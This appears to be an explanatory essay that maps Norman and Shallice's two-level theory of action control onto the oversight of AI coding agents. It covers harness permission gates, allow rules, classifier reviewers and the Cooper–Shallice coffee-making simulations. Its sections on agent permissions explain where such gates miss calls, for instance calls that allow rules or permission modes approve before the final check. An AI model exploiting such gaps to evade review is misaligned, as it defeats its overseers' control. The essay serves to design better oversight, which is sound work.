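# Norman and Shallice's two-level theory of action control as a model for overseeing AI agents

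## The 1980 theory and the agents it is applied to

The Norman–Shallice model is a theory in cognitive psychology about how people control what they do. Donald Norman, of the University of California, San Diego, and Tim Shallice, of the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, England, proposed it in *Attention to Action* (1980). Its central idea is that most familiar actions start and run without deliberate attention, because learned routines compete and the strongest takes control. A second, slower system intervenes when the situation is new or dangerous, or when habit would lead to the wrong action.

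Developers of AI agents face a similar division of labour. An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop, by running commands, editing files or using websites. It may take hundreds of actions for a single request, so nobody can check them all, but few people want it to delete a database unchecked. The theory offers one way to decide which actions should run immediately and which should wait for review. How well this works depends partly on how closely agents resemble the theory's picture of a person.

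### Two problems, one theory

Norman and Shallice started from different interests, according to *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (2021) by Alan Baddeley, who directed the Cambridge unit where Shallice worked. Norman wanted to explain slips of action, such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday morning and driving to the office out of habit. He also had in mind slips that could cause an air crash or an accident at a nuclear power plant.

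Shallice wanted to know what the frontal lobes do and why some patients with damage there behave so strangely. Two of their symptoms seem to contradict each other. In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, where patients sort cards by one feature and must then switch to another, they tend to keep using the old feature even after the tester tells them they are wrong. Yet they are also unusually easy to distract. Norman and Shallice attributed both symptoms to the loss of the supervisory system, which leaves only the competition among routines. If one routine is much stronger than its rivals, the patient cannot stop following it, and if several are about equally strong, attention becomes unstable.

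A grant from the Sloan Foundation brought Norman and Shallice together, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for Norman's part of the work. Their theory appeared in December 1980 as a technical report of the Center for Human Information Processing in San Diego. Baddeley recalls that it was novel enough that they had trouble getting it into a standard journal. It eventually came out as a book chapter in 1986. The theory dealt with action, while the other models of attention that Baddeley considered at the time dealt mainly with perception.

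Norman and Shallice acknowledged that their 1980 evidence was of mixed quality. Many laboratory experiments on attention concerned perception and so did not test their ideas directly. The observations that fitted best were people's introspective reports of how it feels to act on purpose or out of habit. The patient studies provided firmer evidence, though other researchers had carried them out for other reasons.

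The theory nevertheless became influential, in part because Baddeley used it to fill a gap in his own model of working memory, the system that holds information in mind during thought. His model contained a "central executive" that directed attention, but he had no account of how it worked, so he adopted the supervisory system as that account. He also notes the objection that the supervisory system is a homunculus, a little man in the head who does whatever the theorist cannot explain. He answers that a homunculus is harmless as a label for an unsolved problem, provided that somebody then works on the problem. Shallice went on to build a computational model of the system, while Baddeley listed the separate abilities that an executive would need and studied them one at a time. Software designers who borrow the theory face the same problem, because a component labelled "supervisor" does nothing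 until someone specifies what it checks and how.

### Two levels, three modes of control

In Norman and Shallice's theory, a schema is a learned unit of action or thought that can run as a whole, such as "add sugar" when making coffee. Each schema has trigger conditions, which are the features of a situation that make it appropriate, and an activation, which measures how ready it is to take control. The better the situation matches the trigger conditions, the higher the activation. Active schemas inhibit one another in an automatic competition called contention scheduling, and a schema takes control when its activation passes a threshold. The supervisory attentional system (SAS) sits above this level and can raise or lower the activation of schemas, but never selects one itself. People need it for planning and correcting errors, for unfamiliar or dangerous actions, and for acting against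 a strong habit. Its guidance generally leads to better choices than the competition alone, but it is slow and makes people do things one at a time that they could otherwise do simultaneously.

Norman and Shallice derive three modes of control from these two levels. The first is automatic performance. A person may deliberately decide to walk across a path, but the walking itself then needs no attention and does not interfere with other activities. Brushing an insect off the arm does not require even a decision, and the person may notice neither the start of the movement nor the movement itself.

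Most routine actions begin in the second mode, contention scheduling without deliberate direction. The person may well be aware of acting but has not directed the act. Norman and Shallice cite the German psychologist Ach, who in 1905 described people practising a reaction-time task. On the first few trials, they were aware just before responding that they ought to respond. Later that awareness disappeared, and the signal triggered the response by itself.

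Slips belong here too, since no supervisor is monitoring the selection. In a capture error, a more frequent action replaces a similar one that the person intended. The nineteenth-century psychologist William James described someone who went to the bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed and ready for bed. The psychologist James Reason recorded the case of a man who was going to the garage to drive to work and found he had stopped to put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. Norman and Shallice add that a slip may have several causes at once. The sight of the boots or a hidden wish to stay at home might not have been enough alone, but together they were.

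In the third mode, deliberate conscious control, the supervisory system adds activation to a schema the person wants or takes it away from one the person does not want. Norman and Shallice identify this with the will and treat it as a matter of degree, since lifting an arm takes almost none of it and pricking one's own finger to draw blood takes a good deal. They also report a failure of their own, in which one of them had decided against another bite of a very rich dessert but ate it when his attention lapsed for a moment.

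The line between the first two modes is not sharp. The abstract of the 1980 report lists three modes, but its closing summary lists only two, "automatic" and "willed". The two-mode version is more useful for oversight because a designer wants to know which actions can safely run unsupervised. In both of the first two modes, a routine act can run without the supervisory system, even if the person deliberately decided on it beforehand, as with the walk across the path.

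### How a deployed agent works

Definitions of "agent" vary considerably. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and chose not to settle the definition. Under their working criteria, a system had to act with limited human involvement, pursue complex goals, change its environment directly and handle a range of tasks. In practice, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls reliably on its own and write to a computer. A tool call is one action that an agent proposes, together with its target and parameters.

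A language model only produces text. A program around the model, called the harness, turns that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. For example, the request might name the tool "shell", which runs commands on the computer, and give the command "cat README.md", which displays a file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model produces an answer with no tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn of conversation could involve hundreds of tool calls.

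A short example comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, which describes the same cycle in Claude Code, the coding agent of the company Anthropic. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file:

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests, and the output shows three failures.
2. It requests the contents of the source file and of the test file.
3. It requests an edit to the source file and then a second run of the tests, and all three pass.
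4. It reports in plain text that the bug is gone, and the loop ends.

Oversight can act between the model's request for a tool call and the harness's execution of it. A gate is the software step that allows, blocks or escalates a tool call before it runs. A reviewer is the person or model that decides the cases the gate does not allow automatically. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the reviewer is the user, who sees a permission prompt. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows the command "npm test" with an explanation that it runs the test suite. The user can answer yes, no, or yes with a switch to a mode that has fewer prompts. Another option, "Yes, and don't ask again", creates an allow rule, which is a stored permission that lets matching tool calls run without review. For a shell command like this one, the rule stays in force in later sessions on the same project.

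The prompt comes late in the process. For developers who build their own agents on Claude Code, Anthropic sets out six checks that a requested call passes through, in this order:

1. Hooks, which are scripts that the developer writes to inspect or block calls.
2. Deny rules, which block a matching call outright.
3. Ask rules, which send a matching call for confirmation.
4. The permission mode of the session, which may approve whole classes of action.
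5. Allow rules.
6. A function supplied by the developer, which can put the question to a person.

A call that the mode or an allow rule approves never reaches the sixth step. A developer who puts a safety check there to cover every call will therefore miss the ones that somebody has already classed as routine. Anthropic recommends using a hook instead, because hooks also run on those calls.

When the gate blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output, and it typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. The harness enforces the rules whatever the model produces. Written instructions are weaker because they affect which calls the model requests but not which ones the harness permits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the program saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo a bad edit. The program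 cannot do the same for actions on remote systems, such as databases or live deployments, so a check before the action may be the only useful one.

The reviewer can be another model. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user in auto mode, which is now the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. OpenAI describes a similar division in Codex, where a sandbox limits what the agent's commands can technically reach and an approval policy determines when the agent must ask first. A reviewing agent can answer some of those requests in place of the user, but OpenAI does not run it for "routine actions already allowed inside the sandbox".

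Codex resembles Norman and Shallice's theory in outline, since routine actions proceed and a departure from routine calls in the supervisor, but "routine" means something different in each. In the theory, an action is routine because the person has practised it, whereas in Codex it is routine because it stays within set limits. Codex therefore lets an action proceed within those limits even if the model has never produced anything like it, but sends a well-practised command to review if it reaches outside the sandbox.

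### The proposed correspondence

The table sets the parts of the theory beside the parts of an agent that might play the same role.

| Part of the theory | Role in a person | Proposed counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | A learned unit of action that can run as a whole | A behaviour the model learned in training, or a stored routine such as "deploy the code" |
| Trigger conditions | Features of the situation that raise a schema's activation | The context: the user's request, the files read so far, the results of earlier tool calls |
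| Contention scheduling | Competition among schemas until one takes control | The model's choice of one tool call over the others it could have requested |
| Supervisory system | Raises or lowers activation when routine control is likely to go wrong | The gate together with the reviewer |

This is a proposal, and some of its rows are better supported than others. Norman and Shallice were writing about people, but they noted that several problem-solving programs of their day already separated planning and monitoring from the detailed execution of a task. That is somewhat encouraging for applying the idea to software, though those programs had little in common with a language model.

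The row for contention scheduling is hard to check from outside because a harness receives only the tool call the model produced, not its rivals or how close they came to being selected. The row for the supervisory system is weak because a gate differs from the supervisor in the theory. That supervisor belongs to the same mind as the schemas and shifts their activation before one is selected. A gate is a separate program, sometimes with a person behind it, and it acts on a request the model has already made.

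*Automatic Minds* (2025), a paper that compares language models with people under hypnosis, applies the theory differently from the table. It treats a language model as contention scheduling with no supervisory system, and the user's prompt as a temporary outside supervisor. On that reading, supervision enters through the context, which the table lists under trigger conditions, and a gate would be an addition with no obvious place in the theory.

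Evidence from working agents could help show how far the table holds. If it is right, agents should make something like capture errors, using a common command where the task called for a similar but rarer one. A gate that sends novel, dangerous or habit-prone actions to a reviewer should also catch more harmful actions than one that sends the same number at random. If neither prediction holds, the resemblance is only in vocabulary, and designers would do better to start from records of the mistakes agents make.

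## Contention scheduling: how routine actions are selected

In 1980, Norman and Shallice described contention scheduling only in words, so nobody could check whether the mechanism would produce sensible behaviour. Twenty years later, Shallice and the psychologist Richard Cooper turned it into a computer program that simulated making a cup of coffee. When they changed the program's settings, it made errors resembling human slips. Building it also showed how much the original description had left unspecified.

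### From dormant to selected

Schemas form layers. A source schema controls a whole activity, and its component schemas control the parts. In Norman and Shallice's example, selecting the schema for driving a car activates component schemas for steering, accelerating, stopping, overtaking and turning. Each of these is also a source schema for smaller ones, such as braking, changing gear and signalling.

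A schema can be dormant, activated or selected. A dormant schema is stored in long-term memory and does not affect what the person is doing. An activated schema is ready to run but does not control action until its activation passes a threshold and it is selected. Suppose someone has agreed to press a button when a light flashes. The agreement activates a source schema, which activates the component schemas for moving the arm, hand and finger. These stay activated but unselected until the light flashes, which matches their trigger conditions and raises their activation above the threshold.

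Trigger conditions therefore mostly determine when a schema is selected. The driving schema partly activates the braking schema, and the red light supplies the rest of the activation at the right moment. However, attention or motivation can push a schema over its threshold when its trigger conditions are absent, or keep it below the threshold when they match perfectly.

Norman and Shallice call the competition between active schemas lateral inhibition. It is stronger the more two schemas need the same resources. A typist writing "very" uses the left index finger for both the "v" and the "r", so those two movements compete. The right hand types the "y" and can move into position while the left hand is still busy. Inhibition magnifies existing differences in activation, so a schema that is slightly more active tends to become dominant, and two incompatible actions rarely start together.

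Norman and Shallice could not say in advance how strongly any two schemas would inhibit each other. Responses by the two hands, for example, interfere in some experiments and not in others. The theory is therefore hard to refute, because it can explain interference between almost any two tasks by supposing that they share something. Norman and Shallice recognised this problem and said that the more important predictions concern when two tasks should not interfere at all.

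A selected schema keeps running even if its activation later falls. It ends when it reaches its goal, completes its operations, or is actively switched off. It can also stall because it lacks information or a resource, perhaps one that a more active schema is using. So a routine started by mistake will not stop merely because the cues that started it have gone.

Norman and Shallice also suggested that each schema may have its own threshold, which "could become lower with use". A well-practised routine would then respond to weaker cues than a rare one. They had no measurements to support this. Practice might also make schemas more specialised in what they use, so that they conflict with fewer others. *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers* (Caso and Cooper, 2020) cites imaging studies which found that activity in the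 prefrontal cortex declines as people practise a sequence. This fits the idea that practised actions need less supervision, but it does not show that their thresholds have fallen.

### The 2000 computer model

Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, had to add a good deal to the theory before a computer could run it. They labelled each assumption as essential, open to revision, or needed only to complete the program.

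Their main addition was goals. Each schema in the program achieves a goal and consists of subgoals. For example, a schema for spooning sugar from a bowl and another for tearing open a packet can each achieve the goal of sweetening the coffee. Two schemas compete if they achieve the same goal or share a subgoal. The program is otherwise simpler than the theory. A schema is either selected or unselected, and all schemas have the same fixed threshold, so the program cannot be used to test whether thresholds fall with use.

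Five influences change a schema's activation:

- **Top-down influence** comes from a selected source schema or from the supervisory system. A source schema passes on its own activation divided by the number of its subgoals, and only to subgoals that are still outstanding and whose preconditions have been met.
- **Environmental influence** depends on how well the objects present match the trigger conditions.
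- **Self influence** is a schema's excitation of itself, in proportion to its activation. Once the schema has achieved all its subgoals, this turns into inhibition, so that another schema can take over.
- **Lateral influence** is the inhibition from competing schemas.
- **Random noise** breaks ties and makes one run differ from the next.

The program combines them into a net input, IN:

IN = c·[s·self + (1 − s)·lateral] + (1 − c)·[d·top-down + (1 − d)·environment] + noise

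The letters c, s and d stand for settings between 0 and 1. The setting d matters most in what follows, because it fixes how much weight the current task has against the surroundings. On every cycle the program then updates each schema's activation, A:

A(t+1) = θ( P · θ⁻¹(A(t)) + IN(t) )

θ is an S-shaped curve, a shifted and scaled hyperbolic tangent, that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Its inverse, θ⁻¹, turns an activation back into an unbounded number. The program multiplies that number by the persistence P, adds the new input and applies θ to get the new activation. Since θ(0) equals the resting activation, a schema with no input drifts back to rest. With P at 0.80, it covers about half the remaining distance on the unbounded scale every three cycles. Inhibition can push its activation below rest.

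| Setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Range of activation | 0 to 1 | Sets the limits for every schema |
| Selection threshold | 0.6 | A schema above this value becomes selected |
| Resting activation | 0.10 | The level to which a schema returns without input |
| Persistence | 0.80 | How much of the previous state carries over to the next cycle |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 0.001 | The size of the random variation |

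The exact threshold matters little as long as competition between schemas works properly. Above about 0.95, schemas tend never to become active enough to run. Below about 0.50, they tend to run before competition has selected among them, so the program acts quickly but usually wrongly.

Cooper and Shallice gave the program a simulated breakfast tray with 13 objects and 22 schemas, including irrelevant ones such as eating from a spoon. In a typical run, it made coffee in 12 actions over 397 cycles. It selected the schema for making coffee on cycle 6 and the one for adding coffee from a packet on cycle 34. It picked up the packet on cycle 61, tore it open on cycle 90 and poured it on cycle 103. It then spooned in sugar and added milk.

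Much of this order came from the surroundings. For example, once the schema for adding sugar from the bowl was selected, the hand was empty, so picking something up was the only possible step and the only one the environment excited. Noise produced harmless variety, with milk added before sugar on some runs and sugar taken from a packet on others. Besides activation, the program relied on a list of subgoals, which it ticked off, and a separate rule that stopped it from putting a packet down before pouring out the contents.

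### Slips in people and in the program

Reason asked 35 people to keep diaries of their slips, and Cooper and Shallice report that each person recorded just under one a day on average. When Reason asked people how distracted they had been at the time, on a scale from 1 to 7, the median answer was 6. This fits the theory's account of slips, because a distracted person's supervisory system is busy with something else. But the evidence is limited because diaries contain only the slips people noticed, and someone who has just put shaving cream on a toothbrush may infer from the slip that they were distracted.

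The diaries and similar collections contain several kinds of slip, and the program reproduced an example of each kind below.

| Slip | What happens | Everyday example | Example from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A more frequent action replaces a similar intended one | Putting on gardening boots on the way to the car | Drinking, from the sugar bowl, before making the coffee |
| Omission | A step is missing, though the person did not mean to leave it out | Pouring water into a teapot without adding tea | Opening the milk carton and putting it down without pouring |
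| Perseveration | The person repeats a step or subtask without meaning to | Adding spoonful after spoonful of sugar during an interesting conversation | Adding sugar from the bowl, then from a packet, then pouring the packet again |
| Object substitution | The person carries out the intended action on the wrong object | Putting shaving cream on a toothbrush | Pouring from the cereal bowl into the coffee |

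Cooper and Shallice define capture a little more broadly, as an unintended sequence of actions that still suits the surroundings. Drinking too early therefore counts as capture, even though the program was not set up to make drinking more frequent.

Different slips required different changes to the settings. Too much self-excitation produced the capture and the perseveration, while weak top-down and environmental influence produced the omission. Cooper and Shallice produced the object substitution by raising the noise and weakening the link from schemas to objects. They assume that stress, tiredness or divided attention shifts the corresponding settings in people. The simulations show that such shifts would be enough to cause slips, but not that they actually cause them in a tired person.

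### The patient HH

A harder test came from HH, a patient with damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, mainly on the right. Myrna Schwartz and colleagues filmed him at 28 hospital breakfasts and analysed every attempt to make coffee. He put oatmeal in the mug nine times, and butter, salt and orange juice twice each, although he had no trouble recognising objects. "Independent" actions, which contributed nothing to the next essential step, fell from 80% of his actions to 20% as he recovered.

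Schwartz and colleagues thought the damage had weakened HH's top-down control. Cooper and Shallice tested this by varying d, the weight of top-down influence relative to environmental influence, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They ran the coffee task 50 times at each value.

| Value of d | Behaviour of the program |
|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.95 | Makes coffee without errors |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | Often carries out a whole subtask with the wrong object, such as the sugar packet in place of the milk carton |
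| 0.60 to 0.62 | Most closely resembles HH |
| Below 0.35 | Toys with objects, for instance by picking up a spoon and putting it down again and again |

At the values closest to HH, the program varied widely from run to run, as he did from day to day, and a similar share of its actions were independent. But it made few errors, while between 10% and 20% of HH's actions were errors by the researchers' scoring. It also almost never substituted one object for another, which he did often. Cooper and Shallice suggest that HH differed because other parts of the breakfast kept other schemas active, or because he had a further impairment in the link between schemas and objects. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not test either by simulating the whole breakfast or both impairments together.

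Caso and Cooper report that later work with the same model did reproduce the error profiles of such patients quantitatively. That work added noise to schema activations, a different kind of damage from weakened top-down control. The model can therefore reproduce these patients' errors, but this does not establish which kind of damage they have.

Changing s, the balance between self-excitation and inhibition, produced a different kind of failure. With s at the high end of its working range, the program took about 113 cycles to begin its first action and another 390 to finish. At the low end, it took 1,439 cycles to begin but only 445 more to finish. People with Parkinson's disease are similarly slow to start a sequence but may then carry it out fairly normally. In the program, the delay arose because several equally strong schemas were competing at the start. It disappeared when Cooper and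 Shallice required the coffee to go in before the milk and sugar, which left fewer candidates.

The most instructive errors for oversight occur when d is between 0.65 and 0.75. The program picks up the wrong packet, tears it open, pours it and puts it down, all in the right order. Each movement looks competent, so only someone who knows the program should have picked up the milk can see the mistake.

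### A deployment to the wrong place

The same thing could happen to an agent that deploys software. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a developer asks the agent to deploy a new version to staging, a copy of the system used for testing. Most earlier deployments on this project went to production, the live system that customers use. Suppose the agent has a schema for each kind of deployment and the threshold is 0.6.

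| Schema | Activation from the task | Activation from cues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy to staging (intended) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Deploy to production (habitual) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Production passes the threshold and runs, while staging falls short. This is a capture error, because the request favoured staging by three to one but the cues outweighed it. The cues might include a settings file with the production address, or a series of passing tests like those that usually precede a release. They may all be accurate, but they fit the habitual action better than the intended one.

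The example leaves out self-excitation, noise and the gradual build-up of activation over many cycles. It also leaves out lateral inhibition, which would probably suppress staging further, since production has the higher activation. A higher threshold would not select staging either. At 0.7, neither deployment would run. For staging to be selected, something has to change the activation totals, as the supervisory system does in the theory.

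If thresholds fall with use, habit gains a further advantage, because the habitual action can then win even when the situation as a whole favours the intended one. Suppose that repeated deployments have lowered the threshold for production to 0.50, while the threshold for staging is still 0.60. If the cues for production then weaken from 0.55 to 0.42, its total activation is 0.52. Staging is more active, at 0.55, but production runs because it is the only one above its threshold.

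### The same slips without schemas

This account assumes that schemas are separate items with their own activations. Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, questioned that assumption and built a rival model without such schemas. They objected that the 2000 program could not explain how people learn schemas, because its designers had put them in by hand. They also argued that the program kept steps in order by opening and closing the flow of activation at the right moments, but had no mechanism for determining when to do this, which was a large part of what the model was meant to explain. Finally, some patients repeat a subtask after doing something else in between, and the program never reproduced this error.

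They also pointed out that many routines do not divide neatly into units. For example, a waiter might have three regular customers, who take no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls in their coffee. A single schema for adding sugar cannot vary with the customer. If each amount has its own schema, the model does not capture that the routines are nearly the same.

Botvinick and Plaut's alternative is a recurrent neural network, in which the internal activity at each step feeds into the next. The network's input describes the object it is looking at and the one it is holding, and its output is the next action. The combined activity of 50 units between the input and output has to represent everything the network retains about the task so far. Botvinick and Plaut trained it on four versions of a coffee-making routine and two of a tea-making routine, along with 267 single-step examples of what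 can be done with the objects. It made no errors in 300 test runs. It also learned the waiter's three routines, using similar patterns of activity for the steps they share and slightly different ones where the customer mattered.

They then added noise to the network's internal activity to imitate distraction. At low noise levels, the errors occurred mostly at branch points, where one subtask had just ended and several others could follow. The network typically inserted a complete, well-formed subtask in the wrong place. After adding cream, for example, it might add sugar a second time. These errors usually began several steps earlier, when the pattern for "sugar already added" drifted towards the pattern for "no sugar yet". The drift had no visible effect until the network reached a point where the difference mattered.

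This led to the prediction that an interruption in the middle of a subtask should cause more slips than one near its end. Botvinick and Bylsma found this pattern in people who made coffee repeatedly with frequent interruptions. Their result is stronger evidence for the network than its ability to reproduce slips that psychologists had already described, because Botvinick and Plaut could not have adjusted the network to fit data that did not yet exist.

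The network also made capture errors. It was never trained to add cream to tea, so when it did, it had slipped into the coffee routine. Botvinick and Plaut retrained it with different proportions of the two tasks and measured the odds of this error. The odds were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common as tea. A frequent routine can therefore displace a rare one in a system that has no schemas and no thresholds to lower. If people's habits work this way, Norman and Shallice's suggestion about thresholds may be unnecessary.

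### The reply and what came after

Cooper and Shallice were already sceptical of recurrent networks in 2000. They argued that such networks do not store the order of steps separately from the hierarchy of tasks, so disturbing one without the other would be difficult. They also knew of none that produced the omissions seen in human action. Botvinick and Plaut's network partly answered these objections, since it did skip subtasks. In *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, Cooper and Shallice (2006) compared the two models in detail and defended the traditional view that schemas and goals help to cause behaviour. Botvinick and Plaut regarded them as by-products, at least in routine action. In *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, Botvinick and Plaut (2006) replied that Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of their program for basic claims of the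 theory.

*A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory*, a Rice University thesis, describes two experiments that bear on the disagreement. People readily adapted their routines to changed circumstances, and their next step did not depend only on which steps had gone together in the past. These results are hard to explain by learned sequences alone, but they do not prove that people have a hierarchy of schemas, since a supervisory system could also have made the adjustment.

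Later models combined features of both approaches. Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009), in *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, observed that earlier models either did not learn or gave deliberate control no way to intervene, and proposed a recurrent network to fix both problems. Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal (2013), in *The Goal Circuit Model*, kept a hierarchy but included learning, which appears to reduce the need for top-down control over time. Caso and Cooper's model also learns. It keeps explicit schemas but replaces their mutual inhibition with a simulation of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

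For a supervisor, the most important part of the dispute is whether intervention is possible. In the 2000 program, the supervisory system can add activation to a particular schema because each schema is a separate item. In Botvinick and Plaut's network, an instruction to make coffee or tea appears only at the first step, and after that nothing outside the network can favour one routine over another. A supervisor could in principle alter the network's internal activity, but it would first have to know which pattern represented which routine.

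### When nobody can list the routines

A language model is a trained network, so it is closer to Botvinick and Plaut's model than to the program of 2000, which used separate schemas. A designer cannot list all its routines, mark the dangerous ones and set a higher threshold for each, because its developers did not enter routines such as "deploy to production" as separate items with their own thresholds. A designer can still list and inspect routines stored outside the model, such as a deployment script.

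For everything else, the designer has to work with tool calls, because those are what the gate can inspect. This brings back the waiter's problem. If one allow rule covers every use of the deployment command, approving a deployment to staging also approves one to production. Requiring a separate rule for each exact command would keep sending harmless variations to review. A rule that names the target avoids both problems in this case, but only because somebody realised beforehand that the target was what mattered.

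Even a well-written list of calls cannot show whether a call fits the task. The same call to deploy to production can be correct on release day and a capture error when the developer asked for staging. A gate or reviewer therefore needs the user's request as well as the proposed call. Only tests on agents can show whether they slip as Botvinick and Plaut's network does. If they do, the best time to compare the request with the proposed call is between subtasks.

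## The supervisory system: when it is needed and what it does

A reviewer who compared every tool call with the user's request would catch many slips, but nobody has time to review every call. Norman and Shallice faced a similar question about people, who cannot attend deliberately to everything they do. They listed five kinds of task that seem to need the supervisory system:

1. tasks that involve planning or making decisions
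2. tasks that involve troubleshooting
3. tasks that are ill-learned or contain novel sequences of actions
4. tasks that people judge to be dangerous or technically difficult
5. tasks that require overcoming a strong habit or resisting temptation

The list is based mainly on how such tasks feel to the person doing them. In all five, routine selection is likely to go wrong if nothing guides it. The categories overlap, and the abstract of the same report lists only three: novelty, danger and planning.

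### The five conditions in a person and in an agent

People plan when none of their existing schemas will achieve the goal. Suppose someone has two dinner invitations for the same evening. They could use a schema for going out to dinner to get to either house, but not to choose between the invitations. An agent is in a similar position when a user asks it to cut the cost of a company's servers. It could delete old backups, move to smaller machines or switch off a test system, and each option takes only ordinary tool calls. The choice between them needs checking. But agents plan in almost every long task, so a gate triggered by planning would send nearly everything to review. It would make more sense to review the plan once, before the first tool call.

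Norman and Shallice define troubleshooting as planning applied to an action already in progress, after an unexpected error. They cite an experiment in which pianists played while doing a second task. The most competent pianist showed no interference between the tasks, but the others found parts of the music difficult and had "moments of emergency", when they had to recover with less practised techniques. When a specialised schema fails, one remedy is to replace it with a more general one. In software, the more general action often has wider effects. For example, an agent that cannot correct one faulty record might delete the whole table and rebuild it. Troubleshooting transfers well to agents as a condition for supervision, because a failed call usually produces an error message, after which a gate could check the agent's next actions more closely.

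Novelty is harder to transfer to AI agents. A learner driver has to attend separately to the clutch, the mirror and the gear lever, because the schemas are still small and their trigger conditions do not yet fit what happens on the road. Manly (1999) describes how an experienced driver can drive appropriately but rather automatically, with the surroundings prompting each action. For an agent, a novel situation might be its first call to a payment service that nobody on the project has used. However, a learner driver tends to hesitate, whereas a language model can produce an unfamiliar call as fluently as a familiar one. It is also unclear whether novelty should be judged against the model's training or the project's history.

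Danger has little to do with skill. Walking along flat, safe ground needs no attention, but walking along a narrow ledge does, even though the steps are the same. A mistake on the ledge would do far more harm, which justifies giving the right schema strong extra activation. An agent can likewise use the same command to delete a temporary folder or a customer database. Of the five conditions, this one depends least on any resemblance between agents and people, because it concerns the consequences of an error rather than its cause. But Norman and Shallice wrote of tasks that are "judged to be dangerous" without explaining what makes the judgement. If the supervisory system makes it, that system must already be monitoring the task before danger can trigger its involvement.

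The last condition is the need to overcome a habit or resist temptation. Someone who always salts the pasta water may decide to leave out the salt for a guest on a strict diet. They then have to keep suppressing the habit, because they could add the salt in a brief lapse of attention. Similarly, an agent's routine for releasing software might end with an email to all customers, which the user has asked it to skip this time. The harmful call is familiar, and an allow rule may already cover it. A gate that reviewed only unfamiliar calls would miss the email, so it would need some other way to recognise this condition.

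### What supervision adds and what it costs

Each schema can predict and control only a limited part of what a person does. Contention scheduling can choose between schemas but cannot combine the information in them. Norman and Shallice concluded that people must also have mechanisms with wider access, which would draw on information about the person's needs and abilities, monitor schemas as they run, and start building new schemas from existing ones. The supervisory system could compare the two invitations or form a new plan, such as dinner at one house and coffee at the other.

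A reviewer can bring the same advantage to an agent. Suppose one routine deletes old backups every Friday and another upgrades the database, relying on a backup in case the upgrade fails. Each routine may be correct on its own, and only someone who knows about both can see that the deletion should wait. The benefit depends on what the reviewer knows, so a reviewer who sees a single call with no context has little advantage over the agent.

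Supervision is also slow, which makes it unsuitable for fast, skilled movements, and it forces people to do one thing at a time. Unpractised tasks make both problems worse because their schemas are loose groups of smaller ones, and the supervisory system has to boost each separately. When the system adds activation to a schema, it also reduces the influence of cues from the surroundings, so someone who deliberately controls a normally automatic task performs it less smoothly and responds less well to small changes.

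When people try to say digits in a random order, they have to suppress the habit of counting. They count more when they must answer faster, which shows what happens when there is too little time for supervision. Sexton and Cooper (2014), in *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation*, describe brain-imaging work in which part of the left prefrontal cortex also became less active at the faster rates. When researchers disrupted that area with magnetic stimulation, counting increased similarly. The stimulation result is the stronger evidence because it shows that the area helps suppress the habit, not just that it is less active when people hurry.

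These drawbacks affect agents differently than people. Many tool calls can wait a few seconds without harm, whereas a person catching a falling glass has no time to deliberate. Doing one thing at a time is a bigger problem when many agents share one human reviewer, because their requests form a queue. A gate need not reduce fine control, since the model still chooses which call to make.

Norman and Shallice argue that people need attention mainly to start an action, not to carry it out. This fits experiments in which people had to respond to an extra signal while making a movement. They responded more slowly if the signal came at the start or end of the movement than if it came in the middle. Norman and Shallice explain the delay at the end by saying that stopping is itself an action, since other muscles have to counter the movement. The results give some support for checking a tool call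 before it runs, although a single call may start a long script that nobody checks again.

### Evidence from patients with frontal damage

Besides the card-sorting errors, Norman and Shallice cited other evidence that damage to the front of the frontal lobes impairs the supervisory system. Patients with this damage tend to start on a problem without first assessing the situation, and in a 1974 study frontal patients were the most impaired group on the Stroop test. This test might require a person to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. Reading the word is the stronger habit, so naming the colour requires help from the supervisory system.

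Failure of the supervisory system alone could make a patient both rigid and distractible. In the card-sorting test, suppose, with invented numbers, that sorting by colour has an activation of 0.8, because it has been correct until now, and sorting by shape has 0.5. A working supervisory system could take 0.2 from colour and add 0.2 to shape, so that shape wins by 0.7 to 0.6. Without this adjustment, colour keeps winning even after the tester says it is wrong. Now suppose the patient sits at a desk where a pen, a comb and a glass each activate a different schema at about 0.6. A glance or a sound may be enough to put another schema ahead, and the patient turns from one object to the next.

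Utilisation behaviour is one form of this dependence on objects. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews cases going back to 1983, when the French neurologist Lhermitte described patients who used whatever objects he gave them. A healthy person handed a glass by a doctor would probably ask why, but these patients use it and say afterwards that they wanted to. Shallice and colleagues later placed objects on a desk while patients were busy with something else, so that they had no reason to think the examiner wanted the objects used. Some patients used them anyway. According to the theory, the sight of scissors activates the schema for cutting, and the damaged supervisory system does not inhibit it.

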